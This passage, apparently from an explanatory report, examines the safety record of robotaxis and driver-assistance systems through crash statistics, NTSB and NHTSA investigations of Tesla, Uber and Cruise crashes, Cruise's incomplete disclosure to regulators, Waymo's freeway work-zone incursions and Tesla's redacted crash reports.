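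A second objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Both points are reasonable, but a careful driver deciding whether to ride still learns less from the 82 percent figure than the city does.

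Some critics suspect that Waymo's lower injury rate comes partly from empty cars, since a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to hurt. But Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Airbags also fire whether or not a passenger is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by a similar amount, so empty seats are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

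Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to tell whether its fatal crash rate differs from the human one, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. Nearly half of its remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, where its advantage over human drivers is smallest, at 48 percent. The company does not publish who was at fault, so the figures don't show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

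Crash rates leave out some problems. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's statistics and the agency's data. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they noted that federal crash reports omit traffic violations, near misses with children and stalled vehicles that block emergency crews. They cited an incident in which Waymos blocked first responders during a shooting. They also objected that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, and urged it to start. The agency describes its reporting system as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies.

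### Questions to ask about a safety percentage

- Which crashes does it count, and does the comparison group count the same ones?
- Does it include all the miles, and who measured them?
- Were both groups driving on the same kinds of road, in the same places?
- How old are the cars in the comparison, and what safety features do they have?
- Could a driver switch the system off before trouble, and who gets the blame for a crash a few seconds later?
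- How many crashes is the percentage based on?
- Has anyone without a stake in the answer repeated the calculation?

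## What the crash investigations found

Crash rates don't show why cars crash, so investigators have to reconstruct individual crashes second by second. In the United States the NTSB does this, then names a probable cause and recommends changes. It does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It investigated four Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on, and came to criticise the system's design as well as the drivers. NHTSA found no defect in 2017 and reached a similar view in 2024.

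### Williston, Florida, May 2016

Joshua Brown's Model S was travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot when a truck coming the other way turned left across the highway. The car didn't slow down. It passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and Brown died.

Neither Autopilot nor the car's automatic emergency braking reacted to the truck. Tesla had designed the braking to prevent rear-end collisions, not collisions with crossing traffic. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers for *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) and found none whose automatic braking was then designed to handle crossing traffic. A Mercedes failed the same track tests as the Tesla.

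Brown didn't react either, although NHTSA estimated that he could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs his trip from the car's records. He used Autopilot for 37 of the 41 minutes, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. It showed him seven visual warnings and sounded a chime after six of them. He always touched the wheel before a second, louder chime was due, and that was enough to keep Autopilot running. At highway speed, the first warning could take as long as five minutes to appear.

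The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task". Investigators never learned what Brown was doing instead of watching the road. They found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, but some of his devices were too damaged for them to rule it out.

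The board objected to two features of the design. Autopilot judged whether a driver was paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. Autopilot also worked on any road with adequate lane markings, although the manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads. "System safeguards were lacking," said the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, according to Fortune (2017). Tesla said it would evaluate the board's recommendations, but much of its response was about what it told customers. It said it would continue to be "extremely clear" with them that drivers must remain attentive.

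### NHTSA's first verdict

NHTSA had closed its own investigation of the crash in January 2017, eight months before the NTSB finished. It found no defect but noted that this did not prove there was none. It had ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of driver misuse of Autopilot the company had planned for. Tesla's engineers had considered that a driver might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and NHTSA accepted that the company's safeguards dealt with the risk.

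The agency's review of other Autopilot crashes made this easier to accept, because most of them had developed in less than three seconds, leaving even an attentive driver little time to react. The agency called distraction as long as Brown's "uncommon, but foreseeable". It also found that a few drivers had been confused about whether Autosteer was on, but treated these cases as isolated. It addressed the name "Autopilot" only in a footnote, as an issue outside the investigation.

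### Tempe, Arizona, March 2018

The crash in Tempe involved a test vehicle that was not for sale to the public. Uber had fitted a Volvo with an automated driving system that it was still developing, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. On the evening of March 18, 2018, the car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed the road.

The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, but the software kept changing how it classified her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. She had been looking at her phone throughout the trip, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause.

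The board also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture, and Sumwalt called the mistakes of the car and its operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". The board added that Arizona had overseen the testing too loosely, and that Herzberg, whose blood tests showed drugs that can impair judgment, had crossed outside a crosswalk.

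The Tempe crash is also relevant to the Tesla crashes. Uber's operator failed to watch the road even though that was the job, so it would be optimistic to expect every Tesla owner to do better on a long commute. One operator can't show how common the problem is, but the NTSB's reports cite decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation.

The board made six recommendations. According to the trade magazine ISHN, one was that NHTSA should require developers to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads, and should review the plans. The Department of Transportation's policy at the time favoured voluntary guidance.

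### Mountain View, California, March 2018

Five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang was driving to work on Autopilot when his Model X approached a highway exit where the lane markings were faded. The car steered left out of its lane into the paved wedge between the highway and the exit ramp, then accelerated and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang died in hospital.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) lists the steering error first in its probable cause and attributes it to the limits of Autopilot's vision software. It also cites Huang's failure to respond, which the board thought was likely because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The car had warned him to hold the wheel earlier in the trip but gave no warnings in the last 15 minutes, although his hands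 came off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds. At the time, Tesla allowed drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes under some highway conditions.

The NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the metal cushion in front of the barrier had been working. A crash 11 days earlier had crushed the cushion, and the state had not yet replaced it. The NTSB also asked phone makers to lock distracting functions while a vehicle is moving, and asked Apple, Huang's employer, to ban its staff from using phones while driving for work.

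The investigators asked Tesla for any studies of how drivers behave with Autopilot on. Its lawyers replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits." Tesla was already publishing crash rates as evidence that Autopilot was safe, and its cars were recording data that could have shown how people used it.

### Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019

Nearly three years after Brown's death, another Tesla drove under another truck in Florida. A 50-year-old man was driving to work in a Model 3 before dawn when a truck pulled out of a farm driveway without stopping at the stop sign. The car was going 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died.

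The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reports that the driver switched on adaptive cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car sensed no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed, the first warning would have appeared after about 25 seconds without force on the wheel.

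The board again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it thought was likely due to overreliance on Autopilot. The evidence of overreliance is weaker than in Brown's case. Autosteer had been on for less than 10 seconds, the car may not detect a light touch on the wheel, and the car driver's wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. But the truck was in plain view, and he did nothing to avoid it.

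Quicker warnings to keep his hands on the wheel would hardly have helped the driver in this case. Blocking Autopilot on that road might have, although he could also have looked away while using ordinary cruise control. The highway had 34 side roads and driveways within five miles, so it was not the kind of road the manual described for Autopilot. The board therefore listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable roads as a contributing factor. It also listed NHTSA's failure to check that carmakers build in such limits, a check the board had requested after Brown's crash.

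### Recommendations without a response

By February 2020, when the NTSB met about Huang's crash, much of what it had recommended was still undone.

| What the NTSB asked for | Who was to do it | Asked in | Response by February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test collision-avoidance systems at high speeds | NHTSA | 2015 | No action |
| Prevent Level 2 systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for | Six carmakers | 2017 | Five described their plans; Tesla had not officially replied |
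| Find a better way to sense whether the driver is attentive | Six carmakers | 2017 | Five described their plans; Tesla had not officially replied |
| Check that carmakers build in limits on where Level 2 systems work | NHTSA | 2017 | Declined; the agency had "no current plans" to do so |
| Define the data that cars must record about automation in a crash | Department of Transportation | 2017 | No reply |
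| Require companies to report crashes and miles driven with automation on | NHTSA | 2017 | No substantive action |

Tesla had not responded to the board's two recommendations to it for 29 months. During the Mountain View investigation, though, it argued against limiting Autopilot to certain roads, telling the board that such limits don't apply to a Level 2 system "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". In the meantime, it had shortened the time before the first warning and added the lockout for drivers who ignored warnings.

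Tesla could have warned American drivers sooner. A United Nations regulation used in Europe requires a visual warning after no more than 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and Tesla told the NTSB that its European cars complied. In 2020, an American driver going 25 mph could still go a minute without hands on the wheel before seeing a warning.

The board concluded that Tesla had "created a system designed to fail" by relying on drivers to always be attentive. It called NHTSA's approach misguided because the agency waited for problems to occur. It also criticised NHTSA's 2017 investigation, which described Tesla's driver monitoring without evaluating whether it worked and did not measure how often drivers misused Autopilot. Sumwalt said that if those responsible did not act, "then we are wasting our time", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted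 driver, report says*.

One of the board's new recommendations was that NHTSA examine whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot was an unreasonable risk. NHTSA opened an investigation 18 months later. It also began requiring companies to report crashes involving driver assistance, but not the miles driven. The NTSB had asked for both, and in June 2026, almost nine years after that request, two senators were still urging NHTSA to collect mileage.

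### Why NHTSA changed its mind

NHTSA started the new investigation in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) records that the agency expanded the investigation in June 2022 to examine whether Autopilot itself was undermining drivers' supervision. NHTSA had left that question largely unanswered in 2017.

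Its staff reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which somebody had at first alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that they set aside 489, because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had not been on, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
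- In 145, the car lost grip, often on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver seems to have turned off Autosteer by accident while turning the wheel. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but no longer steered itself.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of them, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. A car travelling at 70 mph covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. The driver had less than two seconds in only eight crashes.

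The agency also had records of what drivers did before 135 crashes. In 82 percent, they did not brake or braked only in the last second, and in 78 percent, they did not steer or steered only in the last second. These drivers had satisfied the car's attention checks, so the checks had evidently not kept them attentive. In one March 2023 crash, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that the driver could have seen both the child and the bus.

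These findings differed from what NHTSA had described in 2017. Long periods of distraction no longer looked uncommon, and the agency now had a category for drivers accidentally switching the system off, with 111 crashes in it. The two sets of crashes are not directly comparable, because the earlier one included crashes in which another car hit the Tesla from the side or behind. But the later review was far larger, and NHTSA also had video of many of the crashes.

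The figures alone can't establish that Autopilot made drivers inattentive. Crash data leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time, and distracted people in ordinary cars also brake late. NHTSA had no matching set of crashes without Autopilot. It also declined to compare crash counts between carmakers, because Teslas report many crashes automatically while most other carmakers wait for customers to complain.

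After questioning other carmakers and testing their cars, NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak checks on driver attention with Autopilot, which did a great deal and worked almost anywhere. It also objected that Autopilot, unlike the other systems it tested, switched Autosteer off when drivers adjusted the steering.

NHTSA had earlier mentioned the name in a footnote, but now criticised it as part of its explanation for a safety problem. It wrote that "Autopilot" suggests that drivers are not in control, which may lead them to overestimate the system and "overly trust the automation". It noted that other makers generally used more cautious words such as "assist" or "team". The agency offered no survey or experiment of its own, but its view fits the IIHS telephone survey, in which people were more likely to think risky behaviour was safe with Autopilot than with any other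 name.

### The December 2023 recall

Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, after discussing these findings with NHTSA several times. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars across every model the company had built with any version of Autopilot. Tesla said in the filing that Autosteer's controls may not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners did not have to take their cars in. The update made the visual warnings more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off. It added checks when a driver used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose the feature.

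The update addressed one of the NTSB's 2017 recommendations better than the other. It strengthened the warnings, but it did not change the name or stop drivers from using Autosteer on unsuitable roads.

NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened a recall query the same day to find out whether the update had worked. Its reasons included crashes in updated cars and its own tests of such cars. Part of the remedy also required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it. This was a weakness because the drivers most inclined to misuse Autopilot were the least likely to accept more supervision.

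### Whether the drivers were to blame

A reader of the NTSB's findings could reasonably conclude that inattentive people caused these crashes. Brown ignored Tesla's instructions, was speeding and had eight speeding violations in the previous six years. Huang was probably playing a game. In Florida, two truck drivers failed to yield. Tesla had told owners what to do in its manual and on its screens, and maintained that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads if the driver paid attention.

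NHTSA agrees with much of this. Its 2024 findings depend on the point that an attentive driver could have avoided many of the crashes or made them less severe, but it disagrees with Tesla about what that implies. Under American law, a product can have a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk when owners abuse it in foreseeable ways, as a federal appeals court held in a 1975 case about General Motors wheels. In 2016 NHTSA applied this rule to automation and warned that a system might be unsafe if it did not account for distracted drivers. Even in the 2017 report that cleared Tesla, NHTSA noted that drivers do not always read manuals, so manufacturers must design for inattentive ones.

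The disagreement is therefore about whether Tesla could have predicted the misuse and done more to prevent it. The evidence that the misuse was foreseeable is strong. Tesla's engineers had considered sleeping and inattentive drivers while developing Autopilot, and Brown's death in 2016 showed that the risk was real. By 2018, other carmakers were using better safeguards, such as the camera in Cadillac's Super Cruise that tracked the driver's head. By 2024, NHTSA had concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

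It is harder to estimate how many crashes a better design would have prevented. IIHS found that drivers using Volvo's Level 2 system also became more distracted, so stricter checks would not have kept everyone's eyes on the road. Drivers can also share the blame for a crash when the design is at fault. In 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash in Key Largo between the driver and Tesla.

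### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

The Autopilot investigation mostly concerned drivers who failed to notice a hazard that the car had missed. With FSD, NHTSA has also been investigating errors by the software, such as breaking traffic laws. In February 2023 Tesla recalled cars with FSD Beta because the software could drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane or enter one without fully stopping at a stop sign. NHTSA's review of 956 crashes included 75 with FSD Beta, one of them fatal, but these were not among the 467 crashes it used for its Autopilot findings.

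NHTSA's October 2024 investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility covered about 2.4 million cars. A year later the agency opened another into 2.88 million cars, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The second investigation examined 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light at an intersection and hit another vehicle. The agency also planned to look at how FSD behaves at railway crossings.

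An attentive driver might have prevented some of these crashes, but inattention can't explain why a car tried to run a red light. The reports also don't show how often the fault occurs. With millions of cars covered, 58 reports could reflect a rare fault or a common one that few owners report.

Investigators should also check claims that blame the software, as a crash in Texas shows. In June 2026, a Model 3 ran into a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that he had been using an automated driving assistance system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), and NHTSA began investigating. A month later, federal investigators reported that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down. According to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), this suggests that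 the software was not at fault.

NHTSA's newest inquiries concern Tesla's robotaxis. Besides auditing the Cybercab, the agency opened a review on October 9, 2026, of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. It estimated that there were 1,000 of these robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reported incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence was three links to videos. The agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. If it does, Tesla won't be able to argue that a driver should have been monitoring the car's speed.

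## What companies disclose after a crash: Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

After a crash, the company that built the car usually holds most of the evidence, including the video and the software's records. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise had video of this, but when it told regulators about the crash the next morning, it did not mention the dragging. Three weeks later Cruise lost its permits, and 14 months after the crash GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

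### "Humans are terrible drivers"

In July 2023 Cruise ran full-page advertisements in the *New York Times* and several local newspapers that said in red, "Humans are terrible drivers". *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that Cruise noted in the ads that 42,795 Americans had died in crashes the year before, and said its own cars had been the primary contributor to 92 percent fewer collisions. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA in the late 1970s, called it unscrupulous to use those deaths to promote an "unproven and unsafe product".

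The 92 percent figure counted only collisions that were mainly the Cruise car's fault. Cruise also reported 54 percent fewer collisions of any kind over its first million driverless miles. That number is less flattering but more informative, because a count by fault doesn't measure how a car behaves in a crash that somebody else starts.

The advertisements ran before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, voted on August 10 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across San Francisco. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2023) reports in *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?* that a week later Cruise cars were in two serious crashes within hours of each other, and the California DMV told the company to halve its driverless fleet.

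### The crash on October 2

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman walked into a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets against the signal and paused in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and drove off. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then started moving to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

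Cruise explained that the car moved because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull out of traffic. It should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

Cruise said its car could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Carnegie Mellon engineer Phil Koopman argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid her and that its software lost track of her after a Nissan struck her. He adds that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making its cars wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after such a crash.

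### What Cruise knew and what it said

Most of what the public knows about Cruise's response comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, and its executives set out to correct the story. One wrote that the company was "under siege". The law firm found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew of the dragging at that point, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood.

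At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. This was discussed at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m., attended by 109 people in total. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing called it "the biggest issue". The staff who briefed officials still planned to play a 45-second video and answer whatever questions it prompted.

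| Audience | What Cruise showed or said on October 3 | When the audience got more |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman | A company blog post on October 24 described the dragging |
| NHTSA | A video that stopped at the impact; no mention of the dragging | Full video that afternoon; written description on November 3 |
| California DMV | Disputed video; no mention of the dragging | Full video on October 13 |
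| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging; Cruise says it offered the video, and the commission's analyst says it did not | Full video on October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, played several times | They asked about the movement that day, and Cruise confirmed it |

The city meeting is the best evidence of how much the omission mattered. Cruise's internet connection worked there, so the officials saw the car move off again and asked about it. Where the connection failed, nobody at Cruise described what the officials had missed. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting recall playing the full video, with glitches, but the DMV and one Cruise employee say the footage ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

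Cruise had several chances to correct the DMV's understanding. On October 10 the agency asked for full video from nine cameras by the next day. Cruise instead held a meeting on October 13 and showed a longer, six-camera version that left out the angles showing the dragging most clearly. Officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day. Employees told the law firm that a colleague had expressed relief after the first DMV meeting, saying something like "we dodged a bullet".

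Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA were incomplete too. Federal rules required the reports to describe events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging wrote the first report, and the company's reviewers did not add it. A week later he filed an update saying there was nothing new. Cruise included the dragging only in the third report, after GM urged it to.

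### Two kinds of harm

The woman was injured when the Nissan hit her, and again when the Cruise car hit and then dragged her. Cruise's incomplete account to officials the next day could not change those injuries, but it made it harder for officials to protect other people. The same fault could recur if another pedestrian was low to the ground in front of a Cruise car, and the company later recalled 950 vehicles to fix it.

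The omission explains only part of the delay in taking the cars off the road. The DMV received the full video 10 days after the crash briefing and suspended Cruise's driverless permits 11 days later. NHTSA had the video on the first afternoon and opened its investigation on October 16.

The DMV gave both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose as reasons in its suspension order, so it is impossible to say how it would have responded to a complete account. Cruise might have kept part of its service, since the DMV had only halved its fleet after the two crashes in August, but dragging a person is a more alarming failure.

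The omission also damaged working relationships Cruise needed. According to an employee's message, a California Highway Patrol official said he and his colleagues felt they had been "punked". On the day of the suspension, chief executive Kyle Vogt asked the DMV's director whether he wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident". The Nissan driver had started the crash, but by then the DMV was concerned about what Cruise's car did afterwards.

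### The law firm's verdict and the prosecutors'

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its best argument was that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do.

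Cruise and GM had hired the firm, which did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Those gaps don't make the findings wrong, and the report contains much that embarrassed its clients. Cruise accepted the report and apologised. Vogt and several other senior managers left, and in December 2023 the company cut 24 percent of its staff.

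In 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed with federal prosecutors to a $500,000 fine and three years of compliance obligations to avoid prosecution. A company may accept such terms to end a case, and intent to "influence" an investigation is broader than intent to deceive, but the admission makes it hard to treat the written reports as a clerical error.

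NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required Cruise to report its mileage, traffic violations and major software changes. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that Cruise reached a $112,500 settlement with the CPUC, which had also objected to the company's public claim that it "proactively shared information" with the commission.

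### Why GM gave up

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for GM. When GM (2024) announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, it cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the crash. According to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue.

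The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service in California, and the company then paused it everywhere else, so it earned little and fell further behind while its costs continued. The crash and Cruise's handling of it probably led GM to close the business sooner, though its losses had already made closure likely.

### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo has been open about its crash data, but its cars have had a serious fault that its first repairs did not fix. They kept driving into closed freeway work zones, where people may be working on foot.

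Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen such incursions. It resumed the rides later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

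On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling the incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. The ban will stay until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Despite the headline, the DMV has no power outside California, but Waymo itself extended the pause to Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept its service on city streets running.

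Waymo's nationwide pause was the cautious choice, since a car that misreads a work zone in California would probably misread one in Arizona. Its public explanation was weaker. The company correctly said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, but its description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" is hard to reconcile with its own recall report. The DMV issued its order on November 11, but the public learned of it only on November 17, when the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it.

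In earlier disputes, Waymo answered critics by citing its low injury-crash rate. The comparison behind that rate leaves out freeways, and entering a work zone without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. The recall report was therefore more useful than the crash statistics for judging this danger.

In its stated reasons, the DMV said Waymo's corrections to the software had not worked, but it did not accuse the company of withholding facts. Waymo's disclosure had given the regulator an accurate picture of the fault in June.

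### What the federal crash reports contain

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order covered automated-driving crashes even if they only damaged property, but covered driver-assistance crashes only if they were more serious, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag.

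Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report after ten. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving them five days to report. They also no longer have to report an automated car's minor crash if the property damage is below $1,000, and a driver-assistance crash no longer qualifies just because the car was towed. The changes cut paperwork on uninformative minor crashes, but they also make crash counts from before and after hard to compare.

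NHTSA publishes the reports as tables that list the vehicle, month, place, severity and what the car hit, along with a written narrative. A company can ask the agency to withhold certain entries from the public, including the narrative, as confidential business information, but NHTSA still sees them.

The narrative is often the only part of a crash report that explains the crash. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 entry listed in the table as a collision with a fixed object, with a minor injury and hospitalisation. According to the narrative, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later reported seeking medical care. Readable narratives also let outsiders check a company's claims. Lee read dozens of Waymo's and Cruise's for his 2023 article, and IIHS later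 sorted such reports by severity to compare Waymo with human drivers.

### Tesla's redacted entries

Tesla has left that robotaxi narrative unredacted but has withheld its accounts of several fatal crashes involving driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company also redacted its account of a Model Y that left an interstate in Missouri. A month later, a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla redacted that filing too, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026).

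When the *Washington Post* sued to obtain the withheld fields, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performs. NHTSA had made a similar argument on Tesla's behalf when it withheld the data behind the 40 percent claim.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for software versions, because a competitor who could match crashes to versions might learn which changes had worked. It is much less persuasive for a plain description of where the car was, what it did and whether the driver reacted. Waymo publishes crash narratives in a market at least as competitive, and investigators' reports on earlier Tesla crashes disclosed far more.

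Redaction may also hurt Tesla. "Engaged" means only that the system was on shortly before the crash, not that it caused it. A reader who sees a death, an engaged system and a redacted narrative may assume the system caused the death, and Tesla has withheld the text that could correct that assumption.

Tesla is similarly guarded about the Cybercab. NHTSA sent it 21 questions about how the car meets safety standards, and *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information. NHTSA can read the unredacted answers, whereas Cruise withheld a fact that officials needed to decide whether its cars should be on the road. But Tesla's redactions prevent outsiders from checking either the company or the regulator.

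### Other reasons the outcomes differed

Cruise was not candid and Waymo was, but the severity of their incidents could also explain why Cruise failed and Waymo survived. Cruise's car badly injured someone, while Waymo's November incidents hurt nobody. Severity can't explain why Tesla's cars remained on sale after fatal crashes. The law matters more in Tesla's case, because Level 2 cars need no driverless permit, so the DMV had none to suspend, and a federal recall requires evidence of a defect.

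Waymo also benefited from its size and funding. Cruise had driven about five million miles when the crash happened, too few for its safety record to outweigh one terrible event. By mid-2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 50 times that distance. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, has kept funding it, while GM was weighing Cruise against a profitable car business.

Politics probably played a part too. San Francisco officials had complained before October 2023 about robotaxis blocking streets and emergency crews. One Cruise executive wrote that a city transport official was "only capable of looking for fault on us" while colleagues were debating whether to show that official's agency the video. They did show it, and the agency's officials are the only ones known to have left an October 3 briefing with the full facts.

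## How regulators and courts ruled on the marketing

Regulators punished Cruise for leaving out information when it described a crash to them, while Tesla's disputes have mostly been about what it told buyers. Tesla has changed its wording in California, China and Europe, and in 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay $243 million over a fatal crash. Buyers who say Tesla never delivered a feature they paid for have had much less success in court.

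### What makes an advertisement misleading

Under California law, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, meaning an ordinary buyer who pays ordinary attention. It must be likely to mislead a significant share of buyers. An advertisement that contains only true statements can still fail this test if it gives a false overall impression. A regulator doesn't need to prove that anyone crashed or that the company intended to deceive.

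In a defect investigation, NHTSA looks for an unreasonable risk to safety, and the remedy is a recall that changes the car, as Tesla's did in December 2023. A car without a defect can still be advertised misleadingly. NHTSA found no defect in Autopilot in 2017, but its investigation did not cover the name.

In a lawsuit by a crash victim, a jury decides whether a defect in the car's design or warnings helped cause the crash. The company's advertising and other public statements can be evidence of what the driver expected and what misuse the company should have foreseen.

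| Type of case | Main question | What the accuser has to show about people | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action against a carmaker's licence | Was the advertising untrue or misleading? | It was likely to mislead reasonable buyers | Suspension, or new wording |
| Lawsuit by buyers | Did a false claim cost buyers money? | The buyers in the case saw the claim | Money for the buyers |
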